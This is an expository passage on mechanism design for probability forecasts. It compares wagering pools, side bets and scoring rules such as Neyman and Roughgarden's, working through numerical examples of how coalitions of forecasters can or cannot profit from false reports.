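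The no-arbitrage pool prevents arbitrage by a single player but still allows it by a coalition. If all three forecasters report the same number, whatever it is, each one's score equals the score of the others' combined forecast, so nobody wins or loses money. The forecasters keep the $7 that would have gone to the principal, and side payments can give each of them its honest pay plus a third of the $7. The full group had nothing to gain in the weighted-score pool, because its total there was always zero.

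### Side bets

In both pools, most of the money is not at risk. In the weighted-score pool, the 40% forecaster can lose at most $15.33 of its $100, the 50% forecaster $4.33 and the 90% forecaster $40.33. Lambert and colleagues noticed in 2008 that anyone who reports a probability other than 0% or 100% is certain to get part of the stake back. They also proved that no pool with their five core properties can pay a participant more than double its stake.

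Participants with idle money and different beliefs will want to keep betting. Suppose the 90% forecaster pays the 40% forecaster $58.50 for a promise of $90 if it rains. Each expects to gain $22.50 from this bet, compared with the $13.67 and $8.67 they expected from the pool itself. Both can cover their losses from what the pool will return to them.

Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, call a pool *Pareto optimal* if it leaves no side bet that some participants would expect to gain from and none would expect to lose from, each judging by its own belief. They proved that a pool cannot be Pareto optimal if it is also truthful, never costs the principal money and never gives anyone an expected loss for joining. This holds even if truthfulness requires only that a lie never do better than the truth.

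These aims conflict. No side bets remain only if there is a price for rain at which everyone with a lower forecast has staked everything against rain and everyone with a higher forecast has staked everything on it. The price also has to balance the money on the two sides, so it depends on the reports, and a participant may be able to move it by lying.

In the *parimutuel consensus mechanism*, which Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale described in 1959, each participant reports its belief to a proxy. The proxies keep moving their participants' stakes to whichever outcome offers the better expected return, until no move would improve it. With forecasts of 40%, 50% and 90% and equal stakes, the price settles at 50%. The 40% and 90% forecasters bet their full $100 at even odds, and the 50% forecaster stays out. The two bettors expect to gain $20 and $80, far more than in the weighted-score pool.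 But the 90% forecaster would have got the same bet with any report above 50%, so it has no particular reason to report 90%.

*An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (Freeman and Pennock, 2018) gives an example in which a participant can expect to profit by lying. Three participants with equal stakes believe the chance of rain is 40%, 66.7% and 80%. If all three report honestly, the price is 66.7% and the middle participant expects to gain nothing. If it instead reports 60%, the price falls to 60%, and it buys claims on rain for less than it thinks they are worth. On a $100 stake, it expects to make $5.56.

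They tested how often such chances arise, using forecasts from an online contest on 1,643 American football games, with 64 to 1,574 forecasters per game. The contest had no stakes, so they generated stakes at random. With very unequal stakes, only 55 of the 82,150 participants they checked could gain by lying. Those 55 had stakes about 119 times the average and gained 1% to 2% of their stakes. In random groups of ten, however, about 10% of participants could gain, so the low rate applies mainly to large pools. Both figures assume that the liar knows everyone else's report, which makes lying look easier than it would be in practice.

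Freeman and Pennock point out that theorists usually give up Pareto optimality to keep truthfulness, while racetracks, bookmakers and most other real betting systems give up truthfulness to keep Pareto optimality, because people won't join a pool in which they can hardly bet. But a principal who wants honest probabilities may be better off with a truthful pool that allows little betting than with an active one that distorts reports.

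### Putting more of each stake at risk

Designers found several ways to raise the stakes, but each gave up a useful property. Lambert and colleagues suggested adjusting the scoring rule so that it is most sensitive where forecasts are likely to fall. To do this, every possible group of half the participants plays a small game, in which the other half's reports set the scoring rule. Each participant's stake is split evenly among its games. Participants still do best by reporting truthfully, but the pool loses normality and its protection against split accounts. Lambert and colleagues also suggested dividing the pot in proportion to scores, which removes the limit on winnings but gives participants a reason to misreport.

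The *double clinching auction* of Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan adapts an auction for bidders with limited budgets. It is truthful in the weak sense and does not eliminate side bets. In simulations with real contest data, it came much closer to eliminating them than earlier truthful pools did, and in some cases it almost matched the parimutuel consensus mechanism.

Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, avoid the impossibility result, which covers only pools without randomness. Their simplest design turns the weighted-score pool into a lottery. Each participant receives tickets in proportion to what the pool would have paid it, and one winning ticket takes the whole pool. If it rains, the 90% forecaster would have received $119.67 of the $300, so it has a 39.9% chance of winning the full $300. If it stays dry, its chance is 19.9%. Average payouts are unchanged, so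 honest reporting is still best for a participant that cares only about its average payout. But every participant might now lose its entire stake, so none can be sure of having money left to promise in a side bet.

The lottery makes payouts depend heavily on luck. Even if it rains, the 90% forecaster loses its $100 about 60% of the time. Chen, Liu and Wang suggest running the lottery only some of the time and the ordinary pool otherwise. They also offer a less drastic design, the *surrogate* pool, which scores each participant against a deliberately unreliable copy of the outcome and then corrects for the errors. Suppose the copy is wrong a quarter of the time. The 90% forecaster scores 1.39 if its copy shows rain and −0.21 if it doesn't. When it really rains, these average 0.99, the same as the ordinary score, but the gap between a good and a bad result is twice as large. The rule sets the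 error rate so that the largest possible loss is a full stake. Pairing participants at random then meets Chen, Liu and Wang's definition of Pareto optimality.

That definition counts losses from the random draw as well as losses from the weather. The lottery therefore ties up the participants' money without giving them a bigger bet on their disagreement. The 40% forecaster still expects to gain $8.67, compared with $20 under the parimutuel consensus mechanism. The lottery removes one-player arbitrage only in the strict sense. Someone who reports 65% when the others report 40% and 90% can lose everything in the draw, but still makes $4.17 on average whatever the weather.

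| Design | Does honesty pay best? | One-player arbitrage | Side bets left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score pool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most of each stake is idle |
| No-arbitrage pool | Yes | No | Yes | Principal keeps part of the stakes |
| Double clinching auction | Yes, but some lies may do equally well | No | Fewer | Some side bets remain |
| Parimutuel consensus | Not always | No | No | Some reports may be false |
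| Lottery or paired surrogate pool | Yes, on average | No | No | Payouts depend partly on luck |

### When participants learn from one another

These designs assume *immutable beliefs*, meaning that participants do not change their minds when they learn what the others think. If their beliefs instead move closer together, there is less profit to be made from betting. Suppose each rain forecaster moves halfway towards the group's average of 60% before reporting, so that the forecasts become 50%, 55% and 75%. Their differences halve, and every gain that comes from disagreement falls to a quarter of its size. The principal's profit in the no-arbitrage pool drops from $7 to $1.75, and the most confident forecaster's expected profit from the weighted-score pool drops from $13.67 to $3.42. If all the forecasters moved to 60%, no arbitrageur, coalition or side bettor could profit.

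Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that people who start from the same beliefs, differ only in their private information, and know one another to be rational will not make zero-sum bets with each other. The other side's willingness to bet is evidence about the outcome. If someone offers the 40% forecaster $58.50 for a promise of $90 if it rains, the offer shows that they put the chance of rain above 65%. A forecaster who takes that seriously may no longer want the bet.

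Chen, Liu and Wang regard fixed beliefs and perfect learning as two extremes, and think real people are closer to fixed beliefs. People bet against each other all the time, which supports their view. But the assumption of fixed beliefs is least plausible for participants who respect one another's information, and most of the profit in the worked examples here comes from one forecaster who stays at 90% after two others have said 40% and 50%.

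In their 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues examined the weighted-score pool when participants learn from one another. They assumed that people also enjoy betting, since otherwise the uninformed would stay away. Honest reports are then slightly suboptimal, because the size of the pot can carry information. In one example, an uninformed participant considers an event 50% likely, and a better-informed participant joins only after learning that the event will not happen. A large pot is therefore a sign that it won't. The uninformed participant's report also matters more when the pot is large, so that participant does best to report about 49%. This bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of participants.

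A principal can also attract informed people by adding its own money to the pool. Lambert and colleagues suggest that it join as a participant, with a stake and a forecast. Only forecasters more accurate than the principal can then expect to win money from it.

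## 2020 to 2022: payment rules that leave a coalition no sure gain

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper rule could exclude arbitrage. Before turning to larger groups, Neyman and Roughgarden give a simple rule that does so for two forecasters, in which each receives its own score minus the other's. Suppose only the 40% and 90% forecasters take part. If it rains, the first loses 0.70 and the second gains 0.70. If it stays dry, the first gains 1.30 and the second loses 1.30. Each still does best by reporting its belief, and their total is zero whatever they report, so they have nothing to gain by agreeing on a false report. Any strictly proper score would work as well as the quadratic one.

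With three forecasters, Kilgour and Gerchak's relative scores subtract the average of the other two scores from each forecaster's own. The total stays at zero, but two forecasters can profit at the third's expense.

A larger subtraction stops the pair from gaining but lets all three forecasters gain together. Suppose each forecaster receives its own score minus twice the average of the other two. The pair's own scores then cancel out of its total, so it gains nothing by changing its reports. But the total for all three is the negative of the sum of their scores, so together they profit from bad forecasts. By reporting 30%, 50% and 100% instead of 40%, 50% and 90%, they gain 0.24 whether or not it rains. For a coalition of c members among m forecasters, the multiple that cancels the members' own scores is (m − 1)/(c − 1), and the principal has to choose one multiple without knowing c.

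### Forecasts kept away from 0% and 100%

Freeman and colleagues found the first partial solution in 2020. Their rule starts from a number T, the sum of all m reported probabilities of rain minus m/2, which is positive when the average forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who reports p receives

T^k + k(x − p)T^(k−1)

where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and k is an even number that the principal chooses. This is Savage's construction again, with T^k as the bowl. The other forecasters' reports determine which stretch of the bowl a forecaster is on, and its own report determines the point within that stretch. Since the bowl is strictly convex everywhere, the rule is strictly proper.

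A coalition's total pay depends on its members' reports only through their sum. Freeman and colleagues proved that if every report lies between ε and 1 − ε, and k is greater than (m + 2)/2ε, this total increases with the sum if it rains and decreases with it if it stays dry. Compared with reporting honestly, a coalition therefore earns less on a dry day if it raises its sum, less on a wet day if it lowers it, and the same on either day if it leaves the sum unchanged.

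Limits on reports are common in practice. The prediction market PredictIt accepts only prices from 1 to 99 cents. Systems that use the logarithmic score often have similar limits, because a forecaster who gave 0% to the actual outcome would otherwise lose an infinite amount. A forecaster whose belief falls outside the limits does best to report the nearest permitted number.

Without limits, the rule can give a coalition a sure gain. In the paper's example, k is 2, three forecasters report 0%, and two report 98%. If those two both lower their reports to 97%, each one's pay rises from 0.27 to 0.28 if it rains and from 1.35 to 1.40 if it stays dry. The published figures differ because they leave out the factor k, but the pair gains either way. This flaw is much smaller than the ones Chun and Shachter had found, since the rules they studied allowed arbitrage for almost any disagreement.

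The payments can be far too large or far too small. With five forecasters limited to reports between 10% and 90%, k has to be more than 35. Freeman and colleagues estimate that the principal might have to make payments of around 10^13, but their estimate allows everyone to report 100%. With the limits in force and k at 36, in the worst case all five report 90%, it stays dry, and each owes about a trillion. But if five honest reports average 60%, each forecaster expects to earn only about fifteen trillionths. Dividing all payments by a large constant would make the largest ones affordable, but it would give forecasters in the ordinary case even less reason to care what they report.

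The bound on k is stricter than it needs to be for small groups. With three forecasters, k = 2 excludes arbitrage for every set of reports, including reports of 0% and 100%. If it rains, the total for all three is the square of the sum of their reports, minus 2.25, and the total for any two also rises steadily with the sum of their reports. If it stays dry, the totals rise in the same way with the sum of the probabilities they gave to no rain. So for groups of three, the simplest version of the rule does what Chun and Shachter thought unlikely.

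The rule also pays modest amounts, but it can pay the least accurate forecaster the most. If it rains, the 40%, 50% and 90% forecasters receive 0.45, 0.39 and 0.15. If it stays dry, they receive −0.15, −0.21 and −0.45. The 40% forecaster earns 0.30 more than the 90% forecaster whatever the weather. Each forecaster's report is still its best choice given its own belief, because the report also changes T. But the principal can't use these payments to find out who forecasts well. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails even the minimal requirement that a forecaster who said 100% earn more than one who said 0% when the event happens.

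### A weaker reason to be honest

The second result in the same paper allows any report from 0% to 100% and rules out arbitrage completely, but it relaxes the requirement that honesty be strictly best. A flat fee also meets the relaxed requirement, so Freeman and colleagues looked for rules that do better than a flat fee.

They first found that separate scores are safe only if they have at most two possible sets of payments. One example pays 1 to everyone whose report was on the right side of 50% and nothing to the others, with a report of exactly 50% counting as rain. If a coalition moves one more member to the rain side, it earns 1 more if it rains and 1 less if it doesn't. Adding a third option makes a sure gain possible. Suppose forecasters who report near 50% can receive 0.6 under either outcome. A pair with one member on each side earns 1 in total whatever happens, but could earn 1.2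 if both reported near 50%.

The two-option rule gives the principal little information. The 40% forecaster earns the same for any report below 50%, so it has no particular reason to say 40%.

The paper's next rule pays everyone the score of the median (middle) report. Forecasters have less reason to exaggerate than when they are paid for the average forecast, because exaggerating doesn't move the median. With reports of 40%, 50% and 90%, the median is 50%, even if the 40% forecaster reports 0% instead. A coalition can't guarantee itself a gain, because all its members receive the score of one number, and changing that number lowers the score under one of the outcomes.

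Under the median rule, a forecaster never expects to gain from a lie, and every lie would lower its expected payment for some reports by the others. Freeman and colleagues call this "weakly dominant proper". It gives an incentive to be honest only to forecasters who think they might be in the middle. The 90% forecaster who knows that the others will say 40% and 50% can report anything from 50% to 100% without changing its payment. Since everyone receives the same amount, the payments again don't show who was right.

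Their final rule adds the two, with a small weight on the median. With three forecasters, the principal could pay each one 1 for a report on the right side of 50%, plus a quarter of the median report's score, where that score is scaled to run from 0 to 1. If it rains, the forecaster who reported 40% receives about 0.19 and the other two receive about 1.19 each.

The small weight limits what all three forecasters together can gain from moving the median to 0.75, which is less than the 1 they lose under some outcome when a member changes sides. With equal weights, the combined rule allows arbitrage even though each of its two parts excludes it alone. If forecasters who believe 100%, 100% and 0% all report 50%, their total rises from 5 to 5.25 if it rains and from 1 to 2.25 if it doesn't.

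Freeman and colleagues regard these rules as "compelling practical options" for a principal worried about collusion. That seems right if the principal mainly wants to know which outcome is more likely. But the rules give only a weak incentive to report the probabilities themselves truthfully, and the paper left open whether a strictly proper rule could exclude arbitrage for a group of any size.

### Neyman and Roughgarden's rule

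Neyman and Roughgarden answered the question in September 2021, and their paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in June 2022. With m forecasters, each receives

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average report + α × the probability that this average gave to what happened.

The rule uses the quadratic score, and the principal fixes α in advance. The value of α must be either negative or at least 2(m − 1)²n, where n is the number of possible outcomes. For three forecasters and two outcomes, the penalty is four times the score of the others' average, and α must be negative or at least 16.

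The rule is strictly proper because the second and third terms together are a leave-one-out baseline. A forecaster acting alone can change only its own score. It is harder to show that no coalition, including the whole group, has a sure gain.

For two outcomes, the proof is easiest to follow in terms of each forecaster's *miss*, u, meaning the probability it gave to the outcome that didn't happen. If it rains, the three forecasters' misses are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. A forecaster's own score is 1 − 2u². If U is the sum of everyone's misses, the average of the other reports misses by (U − u)/(m − 1), and its score is

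1 − 2(U − u)²/(m − 1)².

Multiplying this score by (m − 1)² removes the denominator. The forecaster's pay is therefore

1 − 2u² − (m − 1)² + 2(U − u)² + α(1 − (U − u)/(m − 1)).

The expression 2(U − u)² expands to 2U² − 4Uu + 2u². Its last term cancels the −2u² from the forecaster's own score, so for a given U the pay is linear in u. The total pay of several forecasters therefore depends only on the sum of their misses, not on how that sum is spread among them.

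Now take a coalition of c members whose misses add up to V, while the outsiders' misses add up to W. Its total pay is

a constant + 2c(V + W)² − 4V(V + W) − α((c − 1)V + cW)/(m − 1).

As V increases and the outsiders' reports stay fixed, this total changes at the rate

4(c − 2)V + 4(c − 1)W − α(c − 1)/(m − 1).

A coalition has at least two members, so the first two terms can't be negative. If α is negative, the third term is positive. The coalition's total therefore always rises with V.

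If the coalition puts more total probability on rain than its members believe, and it rains, V is smaller than under honest reports and the coalition earns less. If it puts less total probability on rain, it earns less on a dry day for the same reason. If it changes individual reports but not their sum, its pay stays the same whether or not it rains. So no joint misreport can raise the coalition's total pay under one outcome without lowering it under the other.

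When α is 4(m − 1)² or more, the third term outweighs the other two and the coalition's total always falls as V rises, so the argument works in the opposite direction. Neyman's thesis gives the full proof for more than two outcomes. With a negative α, the coalition earns less under the outcome whose total probability it raised the most, and with a large positive α, under the outcome whose total probability it lowered the most.

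### Three sizes of penalty

Suppose the principal sets α to −1, and the 40% and 90% forecasters both report 65% while the 50% forecaster stays honest. The table shows the pay if it rains, then the pay if it doesn't.

| Belief | Pay if all are honest | Pay if two report 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −3.70 / 0.30 | −2.375 / −1.625 |
| 90% | −1.05 / −3.55 | −2.375 / −1.625 |
| The two together | −4.75 / −3.25 | −4.75 / −3.25 |
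| 50% (outsider) | −3.17 / −0.47 | −3.17 / −0.47 |

The pair's total is unchanged, and the outsider loses nothing, because the other two reports still average 65%.

A large enough penalty removes the pair's gain. When the pair moves to 65%, their own scores rise by 0.25 in total. But each one's report also enters the average that the rule uses to penalize the other, and the scores of those averages rise by 0.0625 in total. The pair's gain is therefore 0.25 minus 0.0625 times the penalty factor.

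| What each forecaster receives | Honest total of the pair | Total if both report 65% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 1.26 / 0.06 | 1.51 / 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own score minus the score of the others' average | 0.045 / −0.555 | 0.2325 / −0.3675 | 0.1875 |
| Own score minus four times that score, with α = −1 | −4.75 / −3.25 | −4.75 / −3.25 | 0 |

The middle row is the no-arbitrage pool of Chen and colleagues with equal stakes, except for the scale of the payments. Subtracting the others' average once stops a lone participant from making a sure profit, but reduces the pair's possible gain by only a quarter. Under the pool's formula, the whole group can still collude, since its members can keep the principal's profit by all filing the same report. Neyman and Roughgarden write, incorrectly, that the pool prevents such collusion.

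A factor above four would also allow the pair a sure gain. With a factor of five, the pair would lose by moving their reports together but could gain 0.06 under either outcome by moving them apart, to 30% and 100%. The spread of a coalition's reports stops affecting its pay only when the factor is exactly (m − 1)², and this factor works for coalitions of every size. This is the advantage of comparing each forecaster with the score of an average rather than with an average of scores, where the right multiple depended on how many forecasters had joined the coalition.

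### What α does

With α at zero, the rule would be simpler and easy to interpret, since it would reward a forecaster for its own accuracy and penalise it for the accuracy of the others' combined forecast. It would also be free of arbitrage except in one case that Neyman and Roughgarden identify, when all but two forecasters give some outcome a probability of zero.

Suppose the third forecaster reports no chance of rain, while the other two believe the chance is 40% and 90%. If it stays dry, the third forecaster's miss is zero, and with α at zero the pair's total is −6 whatever the two report. If both report 0% instead of what they believe, they therefore lose nothing on a dry day, and their total if it rains goes up from 0.80 to 6.

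With α at −1, the pair loses 0.65 if it stays dry, so this move is no longer arbitrage. But the pair gains 5.85 if it rains, and both members expect that to be worth the risk. The rule excludes only sure gains, and Neyman and Roughgarden point out that it still allows collusion that is profitable on average. Any negative α satisfies the theorem, but if α is very close to zero, the possible loss is so small that the coalition might ignore it.

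If the outsiders' reports always stay strictly between 0% and 100%, the exception cannot arise, and the principal can leave out α. This restriction is weaker than the one Freeman and colleagues needed, because the limits can be arbitrarily close to 0% and 100% without increasing the payments.

Small positive values of α still leave a coalition a sure gain. Edwards restates the rule in a paper withdrawn in November 2024 and gives the lower limit for positive values as 2(m − 1), which is 4 for three forecasters. This limit is too low, because with α at 4 and a third forecaster who reports 60%, the 40% and 90% forecasters gain 0.28 under either outcome by both reporting 100%.

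The published limit of 16 is slightly higher than necessary in this case. At 12, the rule pays the same as Freeman and colleagues' k = 2 rule, apart from a constant and a factor of two, and their rule excludes arbitrage among three forecasters.

Under the theorem, negative and large positive values of α are equally good, but a principal who wants to know whom to trust should choose a negative one. When α is negative and there are two outcomes, a forecaster who gave more probability to what happened always earns more than one who gave less. In the example, the 90% forecaster earns 2.65 more than the 40% forecaster if it rains and 3.85 less if it stays dry. With α at 16, the less accurate forecaster can earn more, and in the example does so whether or not it rains. If it rains, the 40% forecaster receives 8.2 and the 90% forecaster 6.6. If it stays dry, the 90% forecaster receives 5.8 and the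 40% forecaster 5.4.

### What the principal pays

Most of the payments in the example are negative, so few forecasters would agree to join. The principal can fix this by adding a constant to the payments. Neyman and Roughgarden note that neither this nor rescaling the payments makes arbitrage possible again.

With three forecasters and α at −1, the lowest possible payment is −6, so adding a constant of 6 to each forecaster's payment guarantees that nobody owes money. The constant has to grow with the square of the number of forecasters, because the penalty does. It is 83 for ten forecasters and 9,803 for a hundred. The quadratic score on its own needs a constant of only 1, however many forecasters there are.

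The principal could instead divide all the payments by a large number, but this would also shrink the part of the pay that depends on a forecaster's own report. With a hundred forecasters, a principal who wanted payments to vary no more than an ordinary quadratic score does would have to divide them by about 9,800. A forecaster who misreported by ten percentage points would then expect to lose about two millionths of a unit, compared with 0.02 under separate scores. Forecasters would have little reason to put effort into forming an opinion. The weaker incentive is tolerable for small groups. With five forecasters, the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments is 35, compared with the trillion or so that the 2020 rule could require.

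The principal also spends more when the forecasts are worse. With three forecasters and a constant of 6, each receives 2 if all correctly say 100%, 4 if all say 50%, and 9 if all are certain and wrong. With a hundred forecasters and a constant of 9,803, each receives 2 if all forecast perfectly and about 4,900 if all say 50%. A forecaster acting alone still gains from being accurate, but it gains far more when the others are inaccurate. Sempere and Lawsen found that relative pay gives forecasters a reason to withhold information, and that reason is therefore much stronger here.

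A forecaster's pay also depends mostly on things outside its control. The 40% forecaster's own score differs by 0.40 between rain and no rain, but its pay differs by 4.00. A cautious forecaster might want to hedge, and the simplest way is to misreport.

The total payout under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule is not fixed either. In the example, the three honest forecasters together receive −7.92 if it rains and −3.72 if it stays dry, before any constant is added. A principal with no money to spend, such as one who runs a betting pool, therefore can't simply adopt the rule. Freeman and colleagues had asked whether it might be impossible for a strictly proper rule that always pays out the same total to exclude arbitrage, and that question remains open under this rule.

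### Hiding disagreement at no cost

Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of the US Federal Reserve, which might ask several economists for growth forecasts to learn both the average forecast and how much the economists disagree.

Their rule removes the economists' profit from filing identical reports but doesn't penalize them for it. The 40% and 90% forecasters receive the same total pay if they report honestly, swap forecasts, both report 65%, or report 30% and 100%. All three forecasters can also report 60%, as they would under separate scores, and collect the same total as if they had been honest.

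Coalition members would still need side payments, larger than before. If the 40% and 90% forecasters both report 65% and make no side payments, they expect, by their own beliefs, to earn 0.625 and 1.00 less than they would by reporting honestly. Under separate scores, each would expect to lose only 0.125. To restore its honest pay, the 40% forecaster would have to hand over 1.325 if it rains and receive 1.925 if it doesn't. Neither forecaster would then be better off than if both had reported honestly. An intermediary that files one report for all its customers would also make no profit, so it would have no reason to exist.

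A coalition might still have other reasons to agree. Competing weather teams that hope for a government contract might want to hide which of them is the weakest, and economists might want to look unanimous. Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, any such motive is enough reason to agree if the members can arrange the transfers, because the coalition loses nothing by agreeing.

The new rule protects the group's average forecast better than the individual ones. A coalition that changes the sum of its reports risks a loss under one of the outcomes, so it can misreport without risk only by leaving the sum, and therefore the group's average of 60%, unchanged. Separate scores let a coalition make a sure profit even from reports that shift its average. Under the new rule, a principal who needs only the average can rely on it if the coalition refuses to take any risk.

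## 2022 to 2024: collusion that pays on average

Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, no coalition can guarantee itself a profit by colluding. But a forecaster who reports honestly under a scoring rule already takes a risk, because the reward depends on an outcome such as the weather, and a coalition may also take a risk if every member expects to gain from it. At the end of their paper, Neyman and Roughgarden showed that their rule allows such collusion and asked whether any strictly proper rule prevents it.

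### A gain that every member expects

Let R be the change in a coalition's total pay if it rains, compared with honest reports, and let D be the change if it stays dry. A member who believes the chance of rain is b expects the total to change by

bR + (1 − b)D.

A joint misreport is expected arbitrage if this amount is at least zero for every member and positive for at least one. With more than two outcomes, each member calculates the amount by multiplying the change under each outcome by the probability it gives that outcome, then adding the results.

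Either R or D can be negative, as long as every member thinks that loss is unlikely enough that they still expect the group to gain on average. In the earlier example, where three rain forecasters all say 65% under separate scores, anyone who puts the chance of rain above 15.8% expects the group to gain.

Separate scores allow expected arbitrage only if the members disagree. If they all hold the same belief, each one maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly, so they can't expect to gain by lying together.

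### Forecasters who agree can profit too

Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, a group can expect to gain by lying even when all its members hold the same belief. Suppose three forecasters all believe the chance of rain is 50%, and the principal has set α to −1. If they report honestly, each receives −2 whether or not it rains. If all three claim to be certain of rain, each receives −4 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, for an expected reward of −0.5.

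The lie lowers each forecaster's own expected score from 0.5 to 0. But the rule also subtracts four times the score of the other two forecasters' combined forecast, and the lie makes that forecast worse, so the expected penalty falls from 2 to 0. Each forecaster therefore gains more from the others' lies than it loses from its own. A group cannot make a sure profit this way, because a forecast that scores badly in one kind of weather scores well in the other.

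Changing α does not reduce the expected gain, because the α term has the same average value in both cases. In a group of m forecasters, each one's expected gain is ((m − 1)² − 1)/2, which is 1.5 for three forecasters, 40 for ten and 4,900 for a hundred, before the principal scales the payments down. The gain is zero for two forecasters, where the rule with α = 0 always pays out a total of zero.

Neyman gives a more extreme case in which every forecaster is certain of the same outcome. With three forecasters and α at −1, each expects −4 from saying truthfully that it will rain and 3 from saying that it certainly won't. The false forecast would lose them 7 each if it stayed dry, but they all consider that impossible. The principal therefore receives a unanimous forecast that is the opposite of what they believe.

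Forecasters who disagree can do something similar. If the 40%, 50% and 90% forecasters all report a 0% chance of rain, their total rises by 16.92 if it rains and falls by 8.28 if it doesn't. The total rises on average if the chance of rain is above 33%, and all three forecasters think it is.

| Belief | Expected pay if all are honest | Expected pay if all report 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.30 | −1.20 |
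| 50% | −1.82 | −0.50 |
| 90% | −1.30 | 2.30 |

Each forecaster expects to gain from colluding even without side payments. They would still need a way to enforce the agreement, because the scoring rule is strictly proper and each would expect a higher reward from reporting truthfully while the others lied. The expected gain from doing so is 0.32 for the 40% forecaster and 1.62 for the 90% forecaster.

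A smaller coalition can do this too if it can predict the outsider's report. Suppose the 40% and 50% forecasters know that the third will report 90%. If both report 100%, their combined total falls by 0.99 if it rains and rises by 4.51 if it stays dry. The 40% forecaster expects the total to rise by 2.31, and the 50% forecaster expects it to rise by 1.76. The average of the three reports moves from 60% to 97%, so the rule no longer protects even the group's average when a coalition is willing to risk a loss.

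### Random pairs and random rings

In September 2024, Edwards proposed two strictly proper scoring mechanisms with a random component, intended to keep forecasters from coordinating false reports in advance. Edwards wrote that neither mechanism allows expected arbitrage, "resolving an open question in the field".

Some forms of random scoring are simple enough to work through by hand. Under a *pairs* rule, the principal collects the reports, matches the forecasters in pairs at random, and pays each one its own score minus its partner's. Under a *ring* rule, the principal arranges them in a circle in random order and pays each one its own score minus that of the neighbour on one side. Both rules are strictly proper because the score subtracted from a forecaster's own doesn't depend on what that forecaster reports.

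A small example is enough to check whether these draws stop a coalition. Suppose two of four forecasters form one. One believes the chance of rain is 40% and the other believes it is 80%, but they agree to both report 60%. The sum of their own scores rises from 1.20 to 1.36 if it rains, and from 0.40 to 0.56 if it stays dry, a gain of 0.16 either way.

Under the pairs rule, each coalition member is equally likely to meet any of the other three forecasters. One time in three, the two members meet each other, and their total is zero whatever they report. Two times in three, both meet outsiders, whose scores do not depend on what the coalition does, and the coalition keeps the full 0.16. The pairs rule therefore allows ordinary arbitrage as well as expected arbitrage, because the coalition never loses money, whatever the draw or the weather, and usually makes some.

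Keeping the draw secret does not deter the two members. They don't need to know it, because the same false report is profitable unless they meet, in which case it is harmless.

In the ring, if the two members sit opposite each other, both have outsiders as neighbours, and they gain 0.16. If they sit side by side, one member's score is added to its own pay and subtracted from the other's, so it cancels out of their total. Only the other member's score then affects the total, and the draw decides which member that is.

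| Seats in the ring | Chance | Change in total if it rains | Change if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 1/3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Adjacent, with the 80% member's score left | 1/3 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| Adjacent, with the 40% member's score left | 1/3 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Average over the draw | | 0.107 | 0.107 |

The members expect to gain 0.107 whatever they believe about the weather, the same as under the pairs rule. Even if the two always sat side by side, they would gain 0.08 on average in either weather.

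Under the ring, unlike the pairs rule, a coalition that refused to risk a loss under even a single draw would have to be honest. Some seating orders leave the coalition with only one member's score, and any change to that member's report would then lower the coalition's total in one kind of weather. The payments to all the forecasters also always add up to zero, and they stay small. But the protection against collusion is similar to that of the lottery pools described earlier, which removed sure profits by adding luck. A coalition that collects on many questions can let the luck average out.

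The two rules have the same average because in both of them every other forecaster is equally likely to be the one whose score the principal subtracts. On average, each forecaster therefore receives its own score minus the average score of the others. This is Kilgour and Gerchak's relative score, which still allows arbitrage by any coalition that leaves someone out, as Chun and Shachter proved. For c members among m forecasters,

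average gain = (m − c)/(m − 1) × gain under separate scores.

The draw reduces the gain by a third for two members in a group of four, but by only about 1% for two in a group of a hundred, because they will rarely meet.

Other forms of randomness can't help either unless the colluders dislike risk. A principal could replace any random rule with a fixed one that pays each forecaster the random rule's average payment. Forecasters who care only about expected pay would see no difference, so if the random rule were strictly proper and free of expected arbitrage, the fixed one would be too.

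Edwards withdrew the paper on 25 November 2024. The notice gives no reason, and no corrected version has replaced it.

### Side bets between forecasters

Forecasters with different beliefs can also make side bets that each expects to profit from, without telling the principal anything false. The 40% forecaster would sell the 90% forecaster a promise to pay a dollar if it rains, and both would accept any price between 40 and 90 cents. The principal's payment rule makes no difference, because the money never passes through the principal.

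The winnings from such a bet depend on the weather and not on anyone's report, so a forecaster that cares only about its expected pay still does best to report its belief to the principal. A cautious forecaster might adjust its report to hedge the bet. Side bets matter to the designer of a betting pool, who wants the betting to take place inside the pool, but a principal who only wants forecasts can usually ignore them.

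A side bet also creates no money, since one forecaster wins what the other loses, and there is no single probability of rain at which both could expect to win. Expected arbitrage raises the total that the principal is expected to pay, according to any belief between the lowest and the highest in the coalition. The definition therefore uses the coalition's total, in which side payments cancel out.

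Neyman also defines a broader kind of collusion, *redistributional arbitrage*, in which a coalition can divide its total pay so that no member expects less than from honest reporting and at least one expects more. Every case of expected arbitrage qualifies, since each member can take what it would have earned by reporting honestly plus an equal share of the change in the total. Neyman asks whether any strictly proper rule excludes redistributional arbitrage as well. None does when members disagree, because the definition as worded doesn't require anyone to misreport, so an ordinary side bet satisfies it.

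The idea is more useful if it covers only misreports that at least one member expects to raise the coalition's total. Under separate scores, for example, the 90% forecaster could buy the 40% forecaster's report and file it as 90%. The buyer pays the seller what an honest report would have earned, plus a fee of 0.10. The buyer expects the second 90% report to earn 0.50 more than the honest one, so it expects a profit of 0.40 after the fee. The seller gains 0.10, although it expects the pair's total to fall by 0.50. This is not expected arbitrage, because the members disagree about whether the total will rise. It also differs from a side bet, because the buyer is betting against the principal, who sees 90% twice and never learns of the 40%.

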